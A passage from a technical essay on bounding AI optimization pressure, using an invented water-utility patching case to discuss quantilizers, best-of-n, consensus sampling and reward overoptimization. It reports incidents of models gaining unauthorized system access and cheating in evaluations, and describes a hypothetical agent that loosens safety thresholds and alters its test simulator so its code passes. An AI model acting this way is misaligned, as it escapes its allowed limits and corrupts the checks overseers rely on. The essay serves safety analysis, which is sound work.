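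A record can also look better or worse depending on which tasks people count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, again during evaluations without the usual cyber safeguards. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic later found the fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. If each incident counts once, the water utility's ceiling will differ greatly depending on which set of transcripts it uses.

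| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from cyber evaluations that may have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | below zero |
| 9.2 million flagged for closer review | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1.2 bits |
| 481 million in the widest search | 4 | 1 in 120 million | 6.9 bits |

The first and last rates differ by 11 bits, more than the utility's whole budget. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from tasks with little chance of such an incident, so including them lowers the measured incident rate without making the model safer. The utility should count only transcripts of jobs like its own.

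A clean result for one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence about other kinds. In AISI's tests for research sabotage, no model spontaneously sabotaged research, but a separate AISI analysis of cyber evaluations found that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less, so a utility can't make its base distribution safe just by choosing a weaker model. It also can't rely on an old model's safety record when it adopts a new model. AISI had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

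### Drawing from several models at once

If the utility can't tell which model is safe, it could pick one of several at random for each patch. This averages their harm rates, so one unsafe model can make the mixture unsafe. If two models cause harm one time in a billion and a third causes harm 10% of the time, the mixture causes harm 3.3% of the time.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, limit the bad model's influence by returning only patches that several models could plausibly have written. People choose how many of the models, s, they believe are safe, and the largest number of attempts, R. The procedure then runs as follows:

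1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a patch from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this patch.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all of them, and accept the patch with that probability.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they give a patch probabilities of three, three and six in a million, the two lowest average three and all three average four, so the procedure accepts the patch 75% of the time. If the bad model writes a harmful patch 10% of the time and the other two each write it one time in a billion, the procedure accepts it about three times in 100 million.

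In each round, the probability of drawing a given patch is the average of the probabilities the models assign to it. The probability of accepting the patch is the average of the s lowest of those probabilities divided by the average of all of them. Multiplying the two gives the average of the s lowest, which can't exceed the average for the s safest models, whichever those are. Adding this up over all harmful patches and R rounds gives the guarantee that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

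Kalai and colleagues also show that the result is the same as if the safe models drew R patches and the unsafe ones could only choose which to return, if any. The procedure is therefore like best-of-R with an adversary choosing, and it uses up to log2(R) bits. If the two safest models average one harmful patch in a billion, R = 10 uses 3.3 of the utility's 10 bits and leaves about 6.6 for selecting cheap patches.

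### The price in abstentions

A low R makes the procedure safer but leads it to abstain more often. The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round produces an accepted patch. Z depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all patches, of the lowest probability that any of these models gives the patch. The overlap ranges from 0 for models that never write the same patch to 1 for identical models.

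If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The procedure then abstains up to 35% of the time with 10 rounds (R = 10), and reducing this to 1% could take 44 rounds. If the utility didn't know the overlap, it would have to allow 5.5 bits for those 44 rounds. But Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk multiplier also never exceeds 1/Z, so if the utility knew that Z was at least 0.1, it could allow 3.3 bits for any number of rounds.

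Even harmless models may overlap very little on long texts, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Two models might write the same pump schedule with different variable names and comments, and the procedure would treat these as different patches. The procedure works better for short, constrained answers, so the utility might ask the models to choose pump settings from a list instead of writing free-form code.

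Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images, using two ordinary sources and a third that hid a made-up card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the procedure never returned an image with a hidden number, and abstentions fell from 37% with one round to none with four. No failures in 30 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%. Both ordinary sources were the same image model, so the test didn't cover sources with low overlap.

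The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so the risks add up over many prompts. An unsafe model could influence each answer by up to log2(R + 1) bits, so harms that need several patches can grow as they do under any per-decision budget. The method also fails if fewer than s models are safe on a given job. Models from separate developers may not fail independently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated AISI's evaluation in simulation and found similar problems in models from several providers, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

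### Removing the abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. After R rejections, it shortlists up to s rejected candidates, choosing those that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities that the models gave it, excluding the s lowest, and it returns the candidate with the largest total.

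This adds a second term to the risk bound:

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that an answer chosen in this last step is harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R, but that depends on the overlap. With Z at 0.1 and 44 rounds, the procedure reaches the last step about 1% of the time. If even one in 100 of those answers were harmful, the utility could expect about one serious harm over 10,000 patches. Without any limit on ρ, it would need 132 rounds to bring this term down to one in a million, and with very low overlap no practical number would be enough.

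In simulations with artificially altered unsafe models, 77% of the new method's answers came from safe models, compared with 13% for ordinary consensus sampling. The 13% is low mainly because the ordinary method abstained 76% of the time, and the paper counts abstentions against it. By subtraction, unsafe models supplied the answer about 12% of the time with ordinary consensus sampling and about 23% with the new method. Such answers aren't always harmful, but a utility trying to limit harm would do better to use the ordinary method and give the jobs it abstains on to an engineer.

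## How many bits does a task need?

A budget that keeps the water utility safe is of little use if the patches still don't work. The floor is the smallest budget that could raise the share of working patches from 0.5% to the required 80%.

### Deriving the floor

Let s(y) be the probability that patch y does the job. The base success rate s0 is the average of s(y) over the checked base distribution, just as h is the average probability of harm. The cap keeps Q(y) at or below 2^k × P(y), so

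success rate = Σ Q(y) × s(y) ≤ 2^k × s0.

The success rate can reach s* only if 2^k × s0 is at least s*, which gives the floor:

k ≥ log2(s* / s0).

The utility has to multiply its success rate by 160, which takes at least 7.3 bits. That is below its 10-bit ceiling.

A quantilizer needs only those 7.3 bits if its score ranks every working patch above every other patch. The top 0.625% then contains all the working patches, which make up 0.5% of the base, so 80% of the quantilizer's choices succeed. Best-of-n needs more, because some groups of n draws contain no working patch. Even with a perfect selector, its success rate is 1 − (1 − s0)^n, which reaches 80% at about 321 draws, or 8.3 bits. The difference grows as the required success rate approaches 100%.

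| Required success rate | Floor | Draws for best-of-n | Bits for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 bits | 138 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 7.3 bits | 321 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 7.6 bits | 598 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 7.6 bits | 919 | 9.8 |

The utility can save the extra bit by testing patches one at a time and installing the first that works, with a limit of 321 draws per job. It then draws 160 patches per job on average, so no patch becomes more than 160 times as likely as in the base. The saving depends on stopping at the first working patch, because if the utility drew all 321 and installed the cheapest one that worked, a very cheap patch could become almost 321 times as likely.

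Estimating s0 is far easier than estimating h, because success isn't rare. If 50 out of 10,000 sampled patches work, the 95% interval for s0 is about 0.37% to 0.66%, which puts the floor between 6.9 and 7.8 bits.

### Jobs of unequal difficulty

The floor can be much too low if some jobs are harder than others. Suppose 0.99% of patches work for half the utility's jobs and 0.01% work for the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but making working patches 160 times as likely solves all the easy jobs and only 1.6% of the hard ones, for a total of 51%. To reach 80%, the utility would have to solve 60% of the hard jobs, which requires making working patches 6,000 times as likely, or 12.6 bits.

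In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the share of problems that a language model solves in at least one of many samples. This share, which they call coverage, equals the success rate of best-of-n with a perfect selector. For three of their results, the floor calculated from the average success rate is well below the number of bits that best-of-n used.

| Model and task | One draw | Many draws | Bits used | Floor |
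|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software issues | 15.9% | 56% (250 draws) | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 draws) | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 draws) | 13.3 | 7.7 |

If the problems within each task had been equally hard, best-of-n would have needed less than one bit more than the floor. The rest of the gap comes from hard problems. These models are old, but a newer model will have the same gap wherever its success rate varies widely between jobs. The utility should therefore estimate s0 separately for each kind of job.

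### When the score ranks patches badly

So far we have assumed that the selector identifies working patches without error. A real score is imperfect, so reaching the same success rate takes more bits. Suppose the true quality of patches and their scores are both normally distributed, and a patch works if its quality is in the top 0.5%. The number of bits a quantilizer needs for 80% success then depends on the correlation between score and quality.

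| Correlation | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect ranking) | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 |

A correlation of 0.9 would be excellent for a simulator, yet it uses up nearly all of the utility's 10 bits.

Some selectors stop improving while additional samples are still producing correct answers to more problems. Brown and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on 128 mathematics problems. With 100 samples per problem, at least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 samples this rose to 98.4%. But when they chose one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. At the utility, going from 100 draws to 10,000 would multiply the bound on harm by 100, which a gain of less than one percentage point would not justify.

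### How to draw a performance-divergence curve

Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, and it may differ among the highest scores, the utility has to measure how true performance changes with selection. It can do this without deploying anything:

1. Choose test jobs like the ones in the deployment, and draw the same number of checked patches, N, from the base for each.
2. Score every patch with the score the system will use.
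3. Measure how well each patch really works, by a method independent of the score.
4. Calculate the average true performance of the winning patch for each value of n up to N, and plot it against log2(n).

In the last step, the utility sorts a job's N patches from the lowest score to the highest. The patch in position i wins a random group of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four patches and n = 2, for example, the best patch wins three of the six possible pairs, the next wins two and the third wins one. The utility then weights each patch's true performance by its chance of winning, which uses all the data and is much less noisy than drawing a few groups at random. For a quantilizer, it averages the true performance of the top fraction q instead. To see what a perfect selector could achieve, it uses a formula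 that Brown and colleagues took from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The formula gives the chance that a group of n contains at least one of a job's W working patches as 1 − C(N − W, n) / C(N, n).

The third step is the hardest, because ordinary tests also give wrong results. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, 11.3% of the software problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. A utility with tests like these would underestimate s0 and overestimate the number of bits needed.

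The error bars should come from resampling whole jobs, since patches for the same job succeed or fail partly for the same reasons. The utility should also choose n on one set of jobs and confirm the result on another, because the highest point on a noisy curve is usually high partly by luck.

### The far end of the curve

As n approaches N, the estimate depends on fewer patches, and at n = N it depends only on the top-scoring patch for each job. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each, over a million responses in all, but the last point on its curve depends on only 128 of them. If 80% of those 128 were successes, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way.

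There are no data beyond n = N, and a fitted line can miss a sudden fall there. Suppose one patch in a million exploits a flaw in the simulator and gets the highest score but doesn't work. A test of 1,000 patches for each of 100 jobs would probably not include such a patch. Best-of-1000 would pick one 0.1% of the time, and best-of-a-million 63% of the time.

Extrapolation has sometimes worked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, chose a formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000. They report that their formulas predict true performance accurately, though the same formulas underestimated the proxy score at higher divergences. They also advise caution because the trends may break down once models can actively manipulate the score. Brown and colleagues fitted the logarithm of coverage with a power of n, which worked for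 most models and tasks but was visibly off for one model on formal mathematics.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues drew these curves for language models that follow instructions. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimized answers against the smaller models. As optimization increased, true quality rose and then fell.

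Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, they fitted the gain in true quality with two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts the gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls back to the base's level at d = α / β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks where ln d = α / β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 draws, and loses all the benefit at 16 nats.

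Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the answers from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get a similar effect, so Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence. A utility that plans to use best-of-n therefore needs a curve measured with best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

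The fall in quality is evidence that the score's errors are worse among the highest scores. If quality and errors were independent and both normally distributed, a fixed share of every gain in the score would be a gain in true quality, which would never fall. That share would be half if the two had equal variance. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, the reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

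### How much selection a score can support

The peak depends on how much the score's designers know about true quality. Aouad and colleagues model this with a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the quality of different answers is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

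σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL budget in nats. The second term is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so at best the system picks the best of those 2pM. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the two terms are equal at 7.6 nats, or 11 bits. A larger KL budget can't raise the limit. Once 2pM is large, doubling the amount of data justifies only about one more bit.

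To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality they reached with best-of-n rose roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula remains uncertain, but the results support the practical point that more comparisons bring slowly diminishing returns.

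*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a score can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to selection. It compares any selection method with an ideal one whose outputs are, on average, C times as likely as under the base. If the score's mean squared error under the base is ε², then in the worst case the method's average true reward falls short of the ideal's by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). For the utility, an ideal method that installs only working patches makes each of them 200 times as likely. With a typical error (ε) of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be 35 percentage points, because the errors may be concentrated in the few patches the method selects.

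They also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold, and they observe this on grade-school maths problems. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much it raises the probability of answers that are rare under the base model, and its guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. They measure the win rate, the chance that a selected answer beats an ordinary one, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure. It can still over-optimize at large n, so they propose a variant that doesn't. The win rate suits chatbots, where people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much. It suits the utility less well, because a patch counts as one loss whether it is slightly or far worse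 than an ordinary one.

For a job where patches either work or don't, the two papers largely support the view that plain best-of-n is good enough if people choose n well. The theory doesn't determine n, and the newer methods also have a setting to tune, so the utility still needs to measure the curve.

### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Many developers use a simpler rule than best-of-n: they draw solutions until one passes a test, then accept it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that this rule's accuracy can never exceed the share of passing solutions that are correct. Drawing more solutions raises the chance that one passes without making a passing solution more likely to be correct.

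Suppose the utility's simulator approves every working patch and 1% of the others. Because working patches are rare, only a third of approved patches work, and drawing more patches doesn't change that. For 80% of approved patches to work, the simulator could approve at most about one in 800 of the patches that don't work.

Stroebl and colleagues had language models write short programs, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and checked the accepted programs against a much larger set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. In many cases, a weaker model given unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o given one.

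They then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and −4 to each wrong program that passed. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for each of four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models, even with no penalty for extra attempts. The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts because the easy tasks are solved early and wrong programs are more common on the hard tasks that remain. This rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama models, so the best limit varies by model.

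Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as perfect because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. This is true for a correctly stated mathematical theorem. But the utility's specification is incomplete, so its formal check is closer to the tests they classify as imperfect.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey measured a few points on such a curve for quantilizers. In each of three games, the agents received recordings of people playing and a reward that differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring recordings.

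In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the stated reward was how far right the car was. The agent that maximized this reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but the stated reward was how far it leaned forward, and the maximizing agent leaned over and fell. In Video Pinball, the designer wanted a high score without the ball being trapped, but the stated reward was just the game's score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

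The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01, or 6.6 bits, clearly beat plain imitation. The Hopper quantilizers with larger q didn't improve much on imitation, and the quantilizers in the other two games did somewhat worse than imitation.

Quantilizers may have done well in Hopper because human players who lean forward more tend to play better, although leaning forward is disastrous at the extreme. The guarantee for quantilizers applied only to Video Pinball, where the unstated part of the reward could never be positive, but quantilizers didn't do best there. Too little data may be part of the reason. The top 1% of recordings is about 38 games for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, even the stated reward showed no clear trend as q fell, so the training may not have achieved the intended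 selection.

### Why the curve doesn't reveal rare harm

The curve peaks at the number of bits where extra selection stops helping on average, but selection can become too dangerous far below that number. If the utility's curve peaked at 14 bits, using all 14 would allow a 16% chance of serious harm over the deployment, when the utility tolerates 1%.

More draws can increase the danger below the peak too, even as the success rate improves. With a perfect selector, going from 321 draws to 1,000 raises the success rate from 80% to 99.3% and the bound on the chance of serious harm from 0.3% to 1%. The utility asked for only 80%, so it should use the fewest draws for which the bottom of the error bar reaches 80%.

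Rare harm barely affects an average. At 1,000 draws per job, up to one installed patch in a million might burst a main. If each burst cost $2 million, this would add at most $2 to the average cost of a patch, too little to detect in any realistic trial. A trial of 10,000 selected patches would have at most a 1% chance of including such a patch. Even then, the patch would look like a success if the trial measured only tank levels and electricity bills.

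## What if the task needs more bits than the harm rate allows?

The utility can meet both requirements only if its floor is no higher than its ceiling. The floor requires 2^k to be at least s*/s0, and the ceiling requires it to be at most δ/(N × h). A suitable k therefore exists only if s*/s0 ≤ δ/(N × h), which rearranges to

h / s0 ≤ δ / (N × s*).

The left side compares how often the source produces harmful patches with how often it produces working ones. The utility's source produces one harmful patch for every 5 million that work. On the right, N × s* is the number of working patches the utility needs. It needs 8,000 for 10,000 jobs, so it can tolerate one harmful patch for every 800,000 working ones. The source's rate is about six times lower than that, which puts the ceiling of 9.97 bits 2.6 bits above the floor of 7.32.

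For 100,000 jobs, the utility needs 80,000 working patches, and the limit tightens to one harmful patch for every 8 million working ones. The ceiling falls to 6.6 bits while the floor stays at 7.3, so no budget meets both requirements. At its harm rate, the utility can take ten million draws, which contain about 50,000 working patches. That is enough for 80% of 62,500 jobs, but only 50% of 100,000.

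If the score ranks patches badly, the utility needs more bits than the floor, so a deployment can satisfy the inequality and still need more bits than the harm rate allows. The utility can use the inequality to rule out a deployment early, but before approving one it should replace the floor with the number of bits from its performance-divergence curve.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reaches a similar condition for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those that seemed to give high reward, and stays there. It will probably do well if the states with truly high reward far outnumber the corrupt ones. As with the patches, the ratio of good to bad options matters more than how rare either is.

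### Does selection add danger as fast as power?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) argues that quantilizing adds little to a model that imitates human writing. If people ask such a model how a good person would carry out a task, a single answer is about as safe and useful as a human's. It is very unlikely to lead to an AI takeover, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because answers that do either are rare under the base distribution.

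Drawing many answers and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen answer comes either from imitating a biologist more capable than any now alive, whose invention has unintended consequences, or from imitating a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

Jermyn's argument fits the inequality. Each extra bit doubles both the highest possible success rate and the highest possible harm rate, so their ratio, h/s0, stays the same. But the utility can benefit from selection even if that ratio doesn't improve. Without selection, it would have to install 1.6 million patches to get 8,000 that work, at a 0.16% risk of serious harm. A 7.3-bit quantilizer with a perfect score would provide the same 8,000 from 10,000 installations, also at a worst-case risk of 0.16%, and spare the utility about 1.59 million failed patches.

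The objection is much stronger for tasks in which success is nearly as rare as harm. Even for a single decision, if we tolerate a 1% chance of harm and require an 80% chance of success, success must be at least 80 times as common as harm in the base. Ordinary software patches could easily meet that condition, but a scientific breakthrough far beyond what people have achieved might not.

Jermyn also objects to the number of samples required, since obtaining log2(1/q) bits takes about 1/q of them. Ten bits take about 1,000 samples and 30 bits take about a billion, so he expects larger models trained for longer to be more competitive. The utility can probably manage its average of 160 draws per job, but a task that needs 30 bits could require too many samples to be practical, even if the harm rate allowed it.

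A reply to Jermyn's post argues that he makes the wrong comparison. It says quantilizers should be safer than systems that search freely for the best score, and that nobody proposed them to make imitation safer. MIRI's example of such a free search is a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. The reply claims an advantage for quantilizers only on tasks where the training distribution is safe and success doesn't require much filtering. These tasks have low h and high s0, so they are also the ones where quantilizing can work according to the inequality. Neither the reply nor the inequality shows how many valuable tasks meet these conditions.

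The reply treats an unsafe training distribution as a bigger problem than the trade-off between filtering and safety. It also suggests training a student model on the filtered outputs to avoid the compute needed for sampling. Patches would then take less compute to produce, but the cap wouldn't apply to the student.

Taylor's bound needs only a finite average cost under the base, so it can hold even if the hidden cost of a single action has no upper limit. Another commenter says the guarantee disappears in that case, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist, but this goes too far. The objection applies even less to the utility's version, which limits the probability of harm, because a probability can't exceed 1.

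### Quantilizers and short strategies

A k-bit quantilizer scores about as high as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in k bits. Suppose the base distribution is over computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. The best k-bit program then has probability of about 2^−k. The programs that score at least as well together have at least that much probability, so a quantilizer that samples from the top 2^−k of the distribution does at least as well as the optimizer.

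An optimizer with slightly more than 10 bits can also do as well as a 10-bit quantilizer. Suppose a fixed pseudorandom procedure lists strategies in the proportions of the base distribution. The first 5,000 will include one from the top 0.1% with more than 99% probability. Specifying a position among those 5,000 takes 12.3 bits, plus a short instruction for generating the list. In both directions, the match holds only up to a constant number of bits.

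This might make a quantilizer seem no safer than a powerful AI that can send only short messages. But the equivalence concerns scores, and the danger depends on which strategies the base makes likely. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

log2(1/h) − log2(1/s0) ≥ log2(N × s*/δ).

Making harm certain takes log2(1/h) bits of selection, and making success certain takes log2(1/s0) bits. For 10,000 jobs, harm must take at least 19.6 bits more than success. With the engineers' patches, harm takes 29.9 bits and success takes 7.6, a difference of 22.3.

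Among short programs, a harmful strategy might be simpler than a useful one. If harm took 20 bits and success took 30, every budget large enough for reliable success would also allow guaranteed harm. This is a good reason not to use short programs as the base distribution. The objection is much weaker for a base of trusted human work, although an imitation of that work can still give simple harmful strategies too much probability.

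### Closing the gap

For 100,000 jobs, the utility is short by only 0.7 bits, and several changes could make up the difference. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the utility's case.

| Change | Floor | Ceiling | Bits to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 6.6 | −0.7 |
| A better prompt doubles s0 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| A stronger specification | 6.0 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Engineers take half the jobs | 7.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
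| Engineers take the harder half | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Each job becomes two smaller decisions | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

A better prompt helps only if it raises success more than harm. Jermyn expects that asking for an "extremely capable" person would improve the answers but also make bad outcomes more likely. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey points out that prompting is a kind of selection. He models a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt, which is usually very low. If one human document in a million began with the utility's prompt, the prompt alone could account for as many as 20 bits of selection relative to human writing in general. The utility should therefore estimate h using the new prompt and count bits from there.

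The same applies to a model that learns from its own best outputs. Another commenter on Jermyn's post suggests adding a model's outputs to its training data, so that its idea of "pretty good" research gradually improves. If the utility kept the top half of patches in each of ten rounds and copied their distribution exactly, some harmful patches could become 1,024 times as common. Each round would use one bit, so the new source would be up to ten bits from the original. Jermyn doesn't find gradual improvement reassuring, because it could still lead continuously from ordinary human ability to a dangerous model.

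A stronger specification changes both h and s0, because the utility measures both among patches that pass. It also lowers the pass rate v, but v cancels out of h/s0. The new rule helps only if it rejects a larger share of the harmful patches than of the working ones. Suppose a limit on pressure surges rejects 80% of the patches that used to pass, including 90% of the harmful ones and half of the working ones. Then h falls to one in two billion, s0 rises to 1.25%, and the utility gains 2.3 bits.

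Giving half the jobs to engineers lowers N. This helps more if the utility can tell which jobs are hard. If success rates are 0.99% for the easier half and 0.01% for the harder half, as in the earlier example, giving the engineers the harder half also raises s0. The system could also try every job and abstain when no patch seems to work. This avoids installing useless patches, but the utility has already used the draws and taken the risk that one of them was harmful and looked like a success.

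Dividing a job into smaller decisions can help even more. Suppose each patch has two independent halves that the utility can score and install separately, and a patch works only if both halves do. About 7.1% of halves work before selection and 89.4% must work after it, so the floor is 3.7 bits for each half. The utility makes twice as many decisions, but if each half is 50% as likely to cause harm as a whole patch, the ceiling stays at 6.6 bits.

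This gain depends on single halves causing the harm. If a main bursts only when two particular halves are combined, the probability ratios multiply. Raising each half's success rate 12.6-fold could then make a harmful pair 160 times as likely, the same as if the utility had selected complete patches, and the utility would again be 0.7 bits short. Giving each decision less power, for example by letting a patch control one pump instead of a whole station, could lower h without this problem.

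The utility could also accept a lower success rate or a higher risk. For 100,000 jobs, the inequality holds if s* falls to 50% or δ rises to 1.6%. (Evidence from the deployment itself might later justify a looser budget.)

### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper on quantilizers also describes a technique called targeted impact, which Jermyn understands as an attempt to avoid the trade-off between power and safety. He couldn't follow the argument. The technique seemed to him to produce the same quantilizing algorithm, because its final condition was identical to the one in the preceding part of the paper. He asked readers to explain the improvement, but no reply to his post did.

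If Jermyn's reading is right, targeted impact doesn't help a utility that knows only the average of the hidden harm. The same selection rule can still happen to keep every harmful patch. To do better, the technique would need a safer source of patches or more knowledge of which ones cause harm. The utility shouldn't count on extra bits from targeted impact until somebody identifies that knowledge.

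### When harmful outputs don't score best

The ceiling assumes that every harmful patch ranks at the top. If the utility could show that few do, it could safely use more bits. Write h_q for the harm rate among the top fraction q of patches. A quantilizer's harm rate is exactly h_q, so it stays within the tolerance if

N × h_q ≤ δ.

For 100,000 jobs, h_q can be at most one in ten million. The 7.3-bit quantilizer keeps the top 0.625% of patches, so its h_q could be as high as 1.6 in ten million. If harm were unrelated to the score, h_q would be one in a billion.

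Even a weak relation between score and harm matters when harm is this rare. Suppose the stress each patch puts on the pipes is normally distributed, and a main bursts at six standard deviations above the average. About one patch in a billion then bursts a main. If stress and score are jointly normal, keeping the top 0.625% of patches by score has the following effect.

| Correlation between score and stress | Change in harm rate | Risk over 100,000 jobs |
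|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | falls to about a seventh | 0.001% |
| 0 | none | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | about 5 times | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | about 40 times | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | about 120 times | 1.2% |
| Worst case | 160 times | 1.6% |

A correlation of 0.3 would leave the utility well within its tolerance. But a correlation measured on ordinary patches may not hold for the rare ones that burst mains. For example, a few patches might get their savings entirely from dangerous pump switching, even if savings add only slightly to the stress in most patches.

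If the utility tests patches from the top fraction, it doesn't have to assume a correlation. To show with 95% confidence that h_q is at most one in ten million, it must test 30 million of these patches and find no harm. Getting that many from the top 0.625% requires drawing and scoring about 4.8 billion patches. To justify the same quantilizer under the worst-case assumption, the utility would have to test all 4.8 billion for harm. This makes a large difference if simulating an electricity bill is quick and checking for burst mains is slow.

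Like tests of the base, these tests miss harms the simulator leaves out. If engineers instead inspect 1,000 selected patches by hand and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is three in 1,000, which would permit only three decisions at a 1% tolerance.

Methods for estimating rare probabilities don't remove this difficulty. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes a problem in which people must first specify what counts as a catastrophe. A utility that hasn't thought of pressure surges can't include them in that definition.

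The utility can still use a measured rate for the harms it knows how to test and the worst-case assumption for the rest. The condition becomes

N × (h_q for testable harms + 2^k × h for other harms) ≤ δ.

Suppose tests show that testable harms occur in the top fraction at a rate of no more than five in 100 million, and engineers judge that other harms occur once in ten billion base patches. Multiplying the second rate by 160 gives 1.6 in 100 million. Adding the two rates gives a total risk of 0.66% over 100,000 jobs, which is within the tolerance but now depends partly on the engineers' judgement.

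### Specifying a safer goal

If none of these changes is enough, people could remove the cap and try to describe their goals well enough for an unlimited search to be safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about human goals that would take for objectives that reward outcomes, whatever actions lead to them.

One of their examples closely resembles the water utility case. An electricity provider rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

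Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold V that lies between two baselines. The first is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and do little harm. The second is the average result when a very capable agent pursues a goal chosen without that knowledge, which could mean rearranging the world in ways people would hate.

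Let ε be the average true reward of the capable agent with the uninformed goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where ε is close to zero and V is well above it. They prove that avoiding catastrophe takes at least D/a bits of information about people's goals, where

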